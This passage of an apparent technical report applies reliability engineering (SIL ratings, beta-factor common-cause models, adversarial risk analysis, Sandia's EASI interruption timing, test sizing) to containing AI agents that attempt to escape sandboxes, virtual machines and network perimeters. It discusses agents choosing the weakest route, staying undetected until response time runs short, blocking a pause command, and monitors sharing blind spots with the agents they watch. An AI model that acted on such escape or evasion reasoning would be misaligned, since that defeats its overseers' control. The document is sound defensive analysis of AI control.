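| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
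| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The shutdown system in the fuel depot example, with its PFD of 0.0065, would need SIL 2. A single barrier that met the facility's whole requirement of 1 in 70,000 would need SIL 4. In principle, three barriers that each fail 1 time in 41 could meet the same requirement together, and each would need only SIL 1.

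The last column is for systems that face demands more than about once a year. If demands come often enough, one will arrive soon after the system breaks, so accidents happen about as often as breakdowns, regardless of the number of demands. The sandbox faces 70 attempts a year, so it belongs in this column. The perimeter may not, because an attempt reaches it only after defeating two other barriers.

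A safety function needs more than a low enough PFD to qualify for a SIL. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* separates the requirement for what a safety function must do from the requirement for how likely it is to do it. According to ABB, which sells safety systems, engineers must also show that the system has a suitable architecture and enough "systematic capability", which concerns protection against design errors. Sandboxes fail almost entirely through design errors, so evidence of systematic capability would matter more for them than the calculated PFD.

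### Three meanings of "1 in 20"

Suppose the developer's engineers judge that the sandbox, the virtual machine and the perimeter each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.05. The escape frequency still depends on what they mean by that figure.

In case 1, random failures, each barrier has a 1 in 20 chance of failing at every attempt, regardless of what happened at earlier attempts. That gives 70 × 0.05³, or 0.0088 escapes a year, almost nine times the limit. This case describes barriers whose condition changes from one attempt to the next, such as a person who reviews alerts and is sometimes busy.

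In case 2, separate flaws, each barrier has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a flaw that year that agents can find. A barrier with such a flaw fails every time and one without it holds against all 70 attempts, so the number of attempts doesn't affect the result. An escape needs a flaw in all three barriers, which has a chance of 0.05³, or 0.000125 a year, an eighth of the limit.

Paté-Cornell's distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty helps explain the gap. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, as in the roll of a fair die, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as whether the die is fair. Case 1 treats the 1 in 20 as a fresh chance of failure at each attempt. In case 2, the barrier is either sound or flawed throughout, and the engineers don't know which.

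Software is closer to case 2. Even if a flaw is hard to find and each attempt has only a 1 in 10 chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of 70 independent attempts succeeds is 99.9%, so the difficulty makes little difference to the yearly result.

The low figure in case 2 is the chance of at least one escape in a year. If all three barriers had flaws and the developer did nothing, all 70 attempts that year would succeed, so the average would be 70 × 0.000125, or 0.0088 escapes a year, the same as in case 1. The limit of 0.001 applies to the total number of agents that get out, so the developer can use the lower figure only if it notices the first escape, stops all runs, and repairs the flaws before restarting.

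Case 2 also assumes a fresh draw of flaws each year, because updates remove old flaws and introduce new ones. The assumption is slightly pessimistic for a developer that patches quickly, since three flaws that each last a month may never overlap.

Case 3, shared flaws, is the same as case 2 except that a tenth of each barrier's flaw probability comes from something that defeats all three at once. It could be a defect in software that all of them use, or a mistake by the team that configures them. The shared part is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, and each barrier keeps a separate flaw probability of 0.045:

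0.005 + 0.045³ = 0.0051 a year

That is five times the limit. The shared flaws account for 98% of it, although the engineers have not changed their opinion of any individual barrier.

Case 3 is the closest of the three to a real facility. Its barriers are software, as in case 2, and they usually share some engineers, tools or code.

### The beta-factor model

Case 3 uses the beta-factor model, the usual way to calculate common-cause failures. The model divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ, for failures that disable every component in the group. In case 3, β is 10%.

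| β | Escapes per year with three barriers |
|---|---|
| 0 (case 2) | 0.000125 |
| 1% | 0.0006 |
| 2% | 0.0011 |
| 5% | 0.0026 |
| 10% (case 3) | 0.0051 |
| 20% | 0.010 |

The facility meets its limit only if β is below about 1.8%. Data from the Norwegian oil and gas industry suggest that so low a value is optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) draws on a review of about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and on discussions of the failures with the people who operated the equipment. It suggests values of β from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. The Norwegian handbook of 2013 had used 5% to 7% for the same types of equipment, partly because earlier values rested on expert judgement and nuclear data. Some of the six installations had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment,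 and others had far more than expected.

These figures describe groups of similar components, such as gas detectors. A sandbox, a virtual machine and a network perimeter differ more from each other than two gas detectors do, so their β could be lower, but nobody appears to have measured it. A developer that assumes 1% should be able to explain why β for its barriers is a tenth of β for the valves at those installations.

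Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* attributes a shared failure to a root cause, which explains why one component failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others failed too. To find coupling factors, analysts look for similarities between components, such as the same design, software, installation staff, maintenance staff, procedures or location. In the example facility, one team might write the rules for both the virtual machines and the perimeter. If that team misunderstood which addresses are safe, the misunderstanding would be the root cause, and the shared team would be the coupling factor that puts the same mistake into both sets of rules.

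Rausand recommends modelling known shared causes as separate events and using a factor such as β only for the remainder. In his example, two pressure sensors can both fail because solids block the pipe that feeds them or because someone calibrated them wrongly, and each cause appears separately in the fault tree. An analyst should treat the facility's administrator password the same way, giving it its own cut set and leaving it out of β so that it isn't counted twice.

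This crude model assumes that a shared failure disables every barrier in the group, but a real one may disable only some. If the shared flaws in case 3 affected the sandbox and the virtual machine but not the perimeter, the escape frequency would be about 0.00035 a year, well within the limit. It is therefore worth checking which barriers share a weakness before assigning a single β to all three.

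### Adding a different kind of barrier

To bring case 1 within the limit, the developer needs a fourth barrier that fails at most about 1 time in 9. One option is a second virtual machine around the first, with the same PFD of 0.05 and the same shared flaws. Another is monitoring with automatic shutdown, with a PFD of 0.1, if that rating holds against an agent that tries to avoid detection.

| Escapes per year | Case 1: random failures | Case 2: separate flaws | Case 3: shared flaws |
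|---|---|---|---|
| Three barriers | 0.0088 | 0.000125 | 0.0051 |
| Plus a similar fourth barrier (PFD 0.05) | 0.00044 | 0.000006 | 0.0050 |
| Plus monitoring with shutdown (PFD 0.1) | 0.00088 | 0.0000125 | 0.00051 |
| Same, with 141 attempts a year | 0.0018 | 0.0000125 | 0.00051 |

The extra virtual machine is nominally twice as strong as the monitor, and it is the better choice in case 1. In case 3 it adds almost no protection, because the flaw that defeats the first three barriers defeats it too. The monitor brings all three cases below the limit, provided that it shares no flaws with the other barriers. That rules out running it on the machines it protects, or letting the password that switches off the other barriers switch it off too.

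If attempts reach 141 a year, the cautious value from the review of runs, case 1 fails to meet the limit even with the monitor. The results for cases 2 and 3 don't change, since 70 attempts were already enough to find any existing flaw.

The monitor's effect in cases 2 and 3 depends on what staff do after it catches an agent. Suppose all three barriers have flaws, and the monitor has an independent 1 in 10 chance of missing each attempt. If staff end only the run it caught and let the others continue, the monitor has a 99.9% chance of missing at least one of 70 attempts, and the frequency in case 3 stays at 0.0051. The tenfold improvement requires staff to stop every run at the first detection and find out how the agent got that far.

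These results again give the direct route the whole limit. Against a share of 0.00018 a year, only case 2 would pass.

### Where another barrier helps most

In a facility with several escape routes, an analyst can use importance measures to decide which barriers to spend money on. Two common ones are the Fussell–Vesely measure, which is the share of the escape frequency that involves the failure of a given barrier, and risk achievement worth, which is how many times higher the escape frequency would be if that barrier were certain to fail.

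Suppose the facility has three routes. The direct one has a frequency of 0.0051 a year, as in case 3. On the second, an agent takes over the logging service and then gets through the perimeter, each with a probability of 0.05, which gives 0.0025. On the third, it gets out of the sandbox and finds the administrator password, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, which gives 0.0005. The total is about 0.0081 a year.

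| Barrier or weakness | Share of escape frequency | Increase if it is certain to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | 94% | 7.1 times |
| Sandbox | 69% | 2.4 times |
| Virtual machine | 63% | 1.2 times |
| Logging service | 31% | 6.9 times |
| Administrator password | 6% | 7.1 times |

The shares add up to more than 100% because each escape involves several failures. They show where an improvement could help, and the perimeter has the largest share. The last column is more useful for deciding what must always be working. The password contributes little at present, but the total would rise sevenfold if it leaked to the agents, so changing it after a suspected leak is more urgent than its 6% share suggests. Failure of the virtual machine would barely raise the total because the sandbox and the perimeter would both remain in place on the direct route.

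A monitor on all traffic through the perimeter would reduce the contribution of the direct and logging routes to a tenth of its current value. The total would then be 0.00076 + 0.0005, or about 0.0013 a year, which is still over the limit. The password route's share of the total would rise from 6% to 40%. Giving the virtual machines and the perimeter separate passwords would remove that route and bring the total down to 0.00076. An analyst should therefore recalculate the measures after each change instead of working down the original list.

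### Carrying the uncertainty through

The results so far use a single value for each input, but nobody knows that a barrier's PFD is exactly 0.05. Analysts commonly account for this uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws each input from a range of plausible values, calculates the escape frequency, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimated frequency is.

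Suppose that in case 1 the yearly number of attempts follows the distribution found in the review of runs, which has 90% of its weight between 22 and 141. Suppose also that the engineers are 90% sure each PFD is within a factor of three of 0.05 (between 0.017 and 0.15), with errors in either direction equally likely.

| How the simulation draws the PFDs | Mean escapes per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
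| Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.018 |
| A separate draw for each barrier | 0.017 | 0.001 to 0.06 |
| One draw for all three barriers | 0.065 | 0.0002 to 0.2 |

Uncertainty raises the mean because the true PFD can be 0.10 above its estimate but not 0.10 below it. The design with the monitor passes when calculated with single values, at 0.00088 escapes a year, but with separate draws there is about a 40% chance that its true escape frequency is above the limit.

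The last row applies when engineers may have misjudged all three barriers in the same direction, for instance because they underestimate what the next model can do. This differs from case 3, where the barriers themselves share a flaw. If the same people rated all three barriers, separate draws for each barrier are hard to justify.

The truth probably lies between the last two rows. For the cases in between, an analyst could use copulas, which are functions that join several distributions with a stated degree of dependence. Touzet and colleagues review copulas along with other tools, including Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. Jackson and colleagues consider Bayesian networks better than models that treat every step as independent, but warn that the networks need many more estimates and that experts struggle to give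 well-calibrated ones.

### Are the numbers invented?

A sceptic can object that the 0.05, the 10% and the 0.1 in these calculations are made up, and that multiplying them gives a result that is also made up but looks precise. The fuel depot studies partly support this objection. Their estimates of the total frequency of initiating events ranged from 0.000235 to 11.8 a year, a factor of about 50,000. The depots handled different fuels in different ways, which explains part of the range, but it is hard to believe that one site was 50,000 times as prone to overfilling as another.

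Chambers and colleagues found many weaknesses in the inputs. The most common was taking values from tables in the standard without showing that they suited the site. Analysts usually gave gauges and operators a failure probability of 0.1 each. Nine of the 15 studies gave manual shutdown a PFD of 0.19, which is the chance that at least one of the two fails at those rates. Many studies did not show that their barriers were independent, and some counted the same low staffing level twice, once to argue that nobody would be near the explosion and again to argue that few would die. Only one study tested how its conclusion depended on its assumptions, and it varied just one of them.

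Even so, 11 of the 15 studies recommended adding or upgrading to a SIL-rated shutdown system, which the reviewers considered a good position given the problems in the data. This is only weak evidence that the method gives sensible advice despite poor inputs, because the official investigation had already called for high-integrity systems, and the studies may simply have justified what the companies expected to do.

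A better defence is that the calculation shows which assumption decides the design. These are the effects of changing one input at a time in the facility with three barriers:

| Change | Case 1: random failures | Case 2: separate flaws | Case 3: shared flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many attempts | 2 times higher | No change | No change |
| Each barrier twice as likely to fail | 8 times higher | 8 times higher | 2.1 times higher |
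| β of 1% instead of 10% | Does not apply | Does not apply | 8 times lower |

If a developer believes its barriers resemble case 3, counting attempts more accurately would not affect the result, and separating the barriers would help more than strengthening all of them. To meet the limit by strength alone, with β at 10%, the developer would have to make every barrier five times less likely to have a flaw. That factor of five comes from the assumed 0.05, but the other two conclusions would be the same if the true value were 0.025 or 0.1.

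Describing the barriers in words instead of numbers would rely on the same assumptions but hide them. Someone who calls the facility's three barriers "strong" could mean either case 2 or case 3, and only case 2 meets the limit. Paté-Cornell similarly notes that qualitative risk analysis generally leaves out dependencies and can therefore make failure look much less likely than it is.

This defence justifies comparing designs but not certifying one, because the result depends on the developer's choice of β. With a β of 1%, a developer could correctly calculate 0.0006 escapes a year and announce that it had met its limit. The result also leaves out any route missing from the pathway map.

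The difference between 0.0088 in case 1 and 0.0051 in case 3 also means very little. MIRI's reliability engineer notes that companies with many risks to compare often round probabilities to the nearest factor of ten, and the inputs here don't justify more precision than that. Some conclusions still hold after rounding. For example, with the monitor in place, the facility in case 3 meets its limit as long as no more than about a fifth of each barrier's flaw probability is shared. An outside engineer can investigate whether this condition holds by listing the code, staff, passwords and machines that the barriers have in common.

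## Sizing against a system that searches for weaknesses

Unlike a fire, a capable AI agent may look for the weakest barrier. This is the main objection to using escalation analysis for containment. The calculation for the example facility assumes 70 escape attempts a year and a fixed failure probability for each barrier, and it treats both as independent of what the developer builds. If agents can choose where to attack and learn from earlier attempts, strengthening one barrier may just lead them to attack another.

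### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Terrorism analysts had the same argument in the 2000s. The US Department of Homeland Security and others set priorities for protecting infrastructure using the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) identified weaknesses that can stop such methods from directing money to where it would reduce risk most. In the escape formula, the number of attempts corresponds to threat and the barriers' combined failure probability corresponds to vulnerability, but there is no consequence term.

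Multiplying how often agents probe a service by how often it has a usable flaw underestimates the risk if agents are more likely to probe when a flaw is present. Suppose agents probe the logging service in 40% of weeks, it has a usable flaw in 40% of weeks, and the two are unrelated. Agents then get through in 16% of weeks. Suppose they probe the package service in only 20% of weeks, and it has a flaw in only 20%. Multiplying gives 4%, but if agents can tell when the package service has a flaw and probe it only then, they get through in 20% of weeks. Multiplying makes the logging service look four times as dangerous, although agents get through the package service more often.

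The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the formula as a way to break a risk into parts but called it "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Analysts can in principle use conditional probabilities to handle correlation, as the escape formula does, but the committee saw no similarly simple way to represent feedback, in which a choice about one factor changes the others.

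The same committee judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be close to the state of the art, but found none of its other risk methods yet adequate for supporting decisions. Flood models have some feedback too, because better levees encourage people to build behind them, but the river doesn't respond to the levee. In some of its grant programmes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had cut the weight it gave to threat from 0.20 to 0.10, so that its priorities depended less on assumptions about attackers. An AI developer that requires its barriers to hold against an assumed attempt goes further and gives the threat estimate no weight.

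### Modelling the opponent's choice

Adversarial risk analysis addresses this objection by modelling the opponent's decision instead of giving it a fixed probability. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's proposal for two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best given those responses. The National Research Council also recommended exploring game theory, as well as Bayesian methods that update the probability of an attack as analysts observe the opponent's behaviour.

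Suppose the example facility has two escape routes. The barrier on the direct route fails in 1 attempt in 200,000, and the barrier on the route through the logging service fails in 1 in 2,000. In the past, 69 of the 70 yearly attempts used the direct route. The developer can make only one of these barriers ten times stronger.

| Developer's choice | Escapes per year if agents keep to their past routes | Escapes per year if agents choose the weaker route |
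|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.00085 | 0.035 |
| Strengthen the direct route | 0.00053 | 0.035 |
| Strengthen the logging route | 0.00040 | 0.0035 |

If agents split their attempts between routes in fixed shares, the facility meets its limit of 0.001 escapes a year. If they choose the weaker route, its escape rate is 35 times the limit, and money spent on the direct route does not reduce escapes. To meet the limit against such agents, every route must fail in at most 1 attempt in 70,000, however rarely agents have used it so far. The requirement is stricter if an agent tries several routes in one attempt. With five equally strong routes, each could fail in at most 1 attempt in 350,000.

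Some defenders of conventional risk assessment objected that small invented examples like this one do not show that the alternatives would scale to a real terrorism problem. The objection is fair, because a single counterexample proves only that fixed probabilities can mislead, and a working replacement needs a model of what the opponent wants and knows. Terrorists at least intend to attack, but an AI agent may only be trying to finish its task. It would then probably take the first route that helped, whether or not a weaker one existed.

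The true frequency probably lies between the two columns, so the developer can treat them as bounds. A design that passes in the right-hand column doesn't depend on any theory of the agents' motives.

### Fixing the opponent in advance

Physical security instead uses a design basis threat, which specifies the attacker in advance. For a nuclear site, this includes details such as the attackers' numbers, training and weapons, and whether an employee helps them. The operator then has to show that its guards and barriers would stop that group. The calculation leaves out how often attacks happen, as the conditional benchmark for reactor containments leaves out how often accidents happen.

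RAND, an American research organisation, developed an AI counterpart for protecting model weights from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and defines five security levels, each as the protection needed against one category. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as defence against amateurs, level 3 against crime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target.

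To decide which precautions belong at each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack. The experts helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. A precaution against a method generally belongs to the lowest level at which some attacker scores above 1. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker categories but feasible for one or both of the stronger ones, so only the top levels need precautions against them.

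The levels do not come with failure probabilities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. That may be as much as anyone can honestly claim, but an event tree needs a numerical probability. RAND's scores also refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts make it more likely that one will succeed. A design basis threat that specifies skill but not the number of attempts is therefore incomplete.

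The experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about weak ones, so the highest levels are the least certain. RAND thinks its assessments could be too low, partly because most advanced operations never become public. It also warns against judging an attack by the full cost of developing it, because a state that already has the tools pays much less to use them again. AI agents may have a similar advantage, since any method that one agent finds can take almost no effort for the next to use.

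### When the attacker starts inside

RAND's levels need several changes before they fit containment. Precautions that keep thieves out of the network do little against an agent that starts inside it. RAND also counts on the terabyte size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice or prevent. An agent that only wants to use an outside system may need to send very little data, so a strict cap on outgoing traffic could stop theft of the weights without stopping an escape.

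The closest human equivalent to such a system is an employee who turns against the company. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the framework to research ideas, notes that some secrets can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Companies manage the risk from employees partly through background checks and the threat of prosecution, but these have little effect on an AI agent, which can also run as thousands of copies.

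On the other hand, a developer can watch an agent far more closely than it could watch a person. OpenAI's monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The monitoring can also cover the model's written reasoning, although Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real goals.

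A design basis threat for the example facility has to say what the agent starts with as well as how skilled it is:

| Element | Illustrative threat |
|---|---|
| Skill | The developer's next model, without training to refuse cyberattacks |
| Starting position | Full control of one virtual machine |
| Knowledge | The complete design of the facility, but no passwords |
| Numbers | 100 copies that can share what they learn |
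| Time | 24 hours without interruption |

OpenAI's promise to enforce its boundary against "sustained, sophisticated attempts" would become a usable requirement if the company filled in a table like this. The entries don't need a frequency, but a developer under commercial pressure may choose a threat that its existing barriers can already defeat, so an outside body would be a better judge. The method also doesn't cover an agent that exceeds the stated threat. Such an agent could get through every barrier if they all have the same rating.

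### Sizing barriers by time

A barrier need not hold forever if someone will stop the agent in time. Sandia, an American national laboratory, built a method around this idea in the 1970s for protecting nuclear sites. It is called EASI, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and it ran on a pocket calculator. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, give the formula for a single sensor, which in simplified notation is:

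P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(response arrives in time)

The response arrives in time if the intruder still needs longer to finish than the guards need to arrive. EASI treats both times as independent and normally distributed, so the last term is:

P(response arrives in time) = Φ((D − R) / √(σ_D² + σ_R²))

D is the average delay remaining after detection, R is the average response time, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding time. Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average.

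In one of Bennett and Sasser's examples, a saboteur crosses a fence and an open area, then breaks through two locked doors. Cameras outside have a 30% chance of spotting the intruder, and the sensor at each door has a 97% chance. The guards need 4 minutes to respond. They have only a 35% chance of interrupting the saboteur, who needs just 3.6 more minutes once past the outer door. Improving the cameras' chance of detection to 80% raises the chance of interruption to 75%, and halving the response time instead raises it to 91%.

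In security engineering, the critical detection point is the last point at which an alarm still leaves guards enough time to interrupt an intruder. In *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise, cutting the guards' response time from 146 to 90 seconds moves this point to a later stage of the intrusion and raises the chance of interruption from 54% to 88%. Adding two minutes of delay at the target raises that chance to 99%, after which an extra fence sensor makes no visible difference.

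This method counts only the delay that comes after detection, unlike fire ratings, where the minutes of successive barriers add up. A sandbox that takes an agent ten hours to break adds nothing to that delay if the monitor detects the agent only after the break. Monitoring therefore belongs near the agent, with slow barriers beyond it. An agent that knows the layout might try to stay undetected until the remaining delay is shorter than the time needed to respond.

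### Thirty minutes to alert and thirty to pause

OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the activity likely violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

The response can thus take an hour even if everyone meets the target. Real responses may be faster, since both figures are upper limits, but OpenAI has given them as goals rather than measured performance. The first period also starts only when the monitor surfaces the activity. Suspicious cases pass from the classifiers to slower automated investigators, and any time before the system surfaces a case adds to the hour.

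Suppose the example facility responds in 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15. After detection, an agent needs another 90 minutes to get out, with a standard deviation of 30. The detection probability is 0.9, including communication. Only the response time is based on OpenAI's figures. Then:

(90 − 60) / √(30² + 15²) = 0.89, and Φ(0.89) = 0.81

The chance of interruption is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 73%. EASI's calculator program used a simpler approximation to Φ, which gives 74%. The monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore about 0.27, not the 0.1 that the three-case calculation assumed, and the facility misses its limit of 0.001 escapes a year in two of the three cases:

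| Change to the monitor or barriers | Chance of interruption | Monitor's PFD | Escapes per year, random failures | Escapes per year, shared flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.27 | 0.0023 | 0.0014 |
| Detection probability of 0.99 | 81% | 0.19 | 0.0017 | 0.00099 |
| Response in 30 minutes | 87% | 0.13 | 0.0012 | 0.00068 |
| Delay of 180 minutes | 90% | 0.10 | 0.00088 | 0.00051 |
| Delay of 180 minutes and detection probability of 0.99 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.00009 | 0.00005 |

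If the barriers have only separate flaws, the facility meets its limit even without a monitor.

Doubling the delay brings the PFD back to about 0.1, but delaying further would hardly help, because the monitor still misses 1 attempt in 10. If the standard deviation of the delay doubled too, the PFD would be 0.12 and the case with random failures would narrowly fail to meet the limit. The developer could get the 30-minute response by pausing runs as soon as the alert goes out and investigating afterwards, but false alarms would then cause more interruptions.

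A detection probability of 0.9 is hard to achieve because several steps must all succeed. According to Sandia (2005), the sensor must work, the alarm must reach the control station, and the response force must assess it. If a monitor detects 95% of attempts, 99% of its alerts get through, and staff judge 95% of them correctly, the combined probability is 0.89. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June 2026 and let the evaluation continue, which had the same effect as if the monitor had raised no alert.

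Interrupting an intruder also does not guarantee that the attack will fail. EASI assumes that the guards who arrive can at least hold the intruder until others come, and leaves the size of the force to a separate analysis. For an AI facility, the equivalent assumption is that the agent cannot block the pause. If the command to stop a run passes through a machine that the agent already controls, the agent can block it even if staff decide in time.

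### Where the time estimates can go wrong

A software barrier's delay, 90 minutes in the example, depends on how long an agent takes to find and use a flaw. These times may not follow a bell curve. Suppose 80% of attempts take about 180 minutes, but 20% take only 5 because an earlier agent left behind what they need. The average delay rises to 145 minutes, but the monitor's PFD is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, no better than with the original 90-minute delay. An analyst should therefore treat a repeat attempt through a known flaw as a separate scenario instead of averaging it with the others.

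Wyss and Hendrickson, two Sandia researchers, criticise the traditional estimates for the opposite fault, that they are often too pessimistic. Analysts add up the time for each barrier with little regard for uncertainty or for how people slow down under stress and over a long series of tasks, then reduce the total to an often unrealistic worst case. AI agents don't get tired, so a developer has less reason to expect its delay estimates to err on the safe side.

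EASI also analyzes only one path at a time. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* advises examining every path if the facility is simple enough, and otherwise using a larger model to help find the most critical ones. For the example facility, this means repeating the calculation for the logging service, the shared password and every other route on the pathway map. A monitor that watches only the sandboxes might detect nothing on some of these routes.

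### How long a margin lasts

With a delay of 180 minutes and a response time of 60, the example facility has a threefold margin. Better models will probably use it up. If the time an agent needs to breach the barriers halved every 4.7 months, the margin would last:

4.7 × log₂ 3 = 7.4 months

After that, the average delay would be no longer than the average response time, and even a detected agent would escape about half the time. The facility would fail to meet its limit well before then, because with shared flaws it needs a delay of at least about 102 minutes, and the delay would fall to that level in about 4 months.

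The 4.7-month rate comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and describes task length rather than breach time. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A model can become able to finish longer tasks without getting faster at a particular short one, so breach times may fall more slowly than task lengths rise. They could also fall suddenly if a new model finds a flaw that older models missed.

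The trend itself is uncertain. AISI's estimate in November 2025 was 8 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Applying each rate to breach time gives:

| Breach time halves every | Months until the facility misses its limit (shared flaws) | Months until the threefold margin is gone |
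|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| 5.7 months | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 8 months | 6.6 | 12.7 |

Even the top row may be too optimistic. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what the models can do. But the tasks covered only some of the skills that a real attack needs, and AISI says its results do not show how models would fare against defended systems. It also stresses that its curve is not a prediction.

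Capability can also rise between releases. After testing one version of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer one, which completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 tries. No model had finished that attack before. Training runs constantly produce new versions, so a developer that recalculates its margins only when it releases a model would miss a change like that.

Adding delay is an inefficient way to keep up. To still have a threefold margin after a year at the 4.7-month rate, the barriers would have to start with a delay of nearly 18 hours. Cutting the response from 60 minutes to 1 would help more, since the gain would last almost 28 months at the same rate. Only an automatic stop can be that fast, but false alarms make it disruptive. If 1 run in 1,000 triggered a false alarm, the facility's 200,000 runs a year would produce 200 unnecessary stops. To limit the disruption, the developer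 could automatically freeze the flagged run and close the perimeter, then let staff decide whether to stop everything else.

Another option is a delay that does not depend on the agent's skill. If the facility holds all outgoing data for three hours before releasing it, a more capable model waits as long as a less capable one unless it can defeat the hold. This would suit logs and finished results, but not services that need an immediate answer.

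OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards can grow with capability. Automated defenders could shorten response times. But if the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, they may share blind spots, in which case the monitor would not count as an independent barrier. Until a developer has evidence that its defences improve as fast as its agents, it should give every rating based on breach time an expiry date. In this example, that date would be less than four months away.

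## Testing whether a barrier meets its rating

The ratings in the worked example come from engineers' judgement. Once a barrier exists, the developer can check its rating by having agents try to get through it and counting how often they succeed. This works for a modest rating such as 1 in 20, but not for a very strong one. The reliability of the check also depends on how closely the test resembles a real escape attempt.

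### How many clean trials a rating needs

If a barrier fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a barrier as weak as p would rarely have passed, so the result supports a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below p at 95% confidence. The number of trials needed is:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up

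| PFD to support | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 70,000 | about 210,000 |

The last row is what the example facility needs from its three barriers together.

Each trial has to be a whole sustained attempt, because the rating refers to whole attempts. Under the illustrative design basis threat, an attempt is 100 copies of an agent working for 24 hours, or 2,400 agent-hours. The 59 trials would take about 142,000 agent-hours, a seventh of what the facility uses in a year, and the 2,995 trials would take more than it uses in seven years.

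Testing the barriers one at a time takes far fewer trials. With 59 failure-free trials of each barrier, or 177 in total, the developer could support a PFD of 0.05 for each of the three, and multiplying these gives 0.000125. Supporting that figure by testing the whole facility would take about 24,000 trials. The smaller number depends on assuming that the barriers fail independently, which separate tests cannot check. Each test also has to start with the agent in control of everything in front of the barrier, so a test of the perimeter begins with an agent already on the internal network.

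A good barrier can easily fail such a test. One with a true PFD of 0.01, five times better than its rating, has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 trials. A barrier needs a PFD of about 1 in 1,150 to have a 95% chance of passing. A developer that wants to allow for one failure can plan a test of 93 trials, since one failure in 93 also supports a PFD below 0.05.

The developer has to choose the number of trials and the number of permitted failures before testing starts. Suppose a barrier has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.05, and passing a test requires 59 trials without a failure. The barrier has only a 5% chance of passing any one test. But if the developer makes a small patch after each failed test and starts again, and the patches don't change the PFD, the barrier has nearly a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

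### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Showing through testing that software meets aviation's limit of 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the obvious shortcuts. Testers can't extrapolate from the rate at which they find and fix faults, for example, because failures become too rare to provide data as a program approaches the required reliability.

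The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and multiply their failure probabilities. Knight and Leveson tried this in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An analyst therefore has to measure how often the versions fail together, and for very reliable programs that takes as long as testing the whole system. A developer that multiplies the ratings of a sandbox, a virtual machine and a perimeter has the same problem.

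Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts without a strong opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it roughly even odds of surviving another 1,000. Likewise, 59 clean trials give about even odds that the next 59 will be clean. A claim that goes far beyond the length of the test needs other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini found none of these sources strong enough to support claims like those made in aviation. They argued that nobody could know in advance that they had such reliable software, not that it is impossible.

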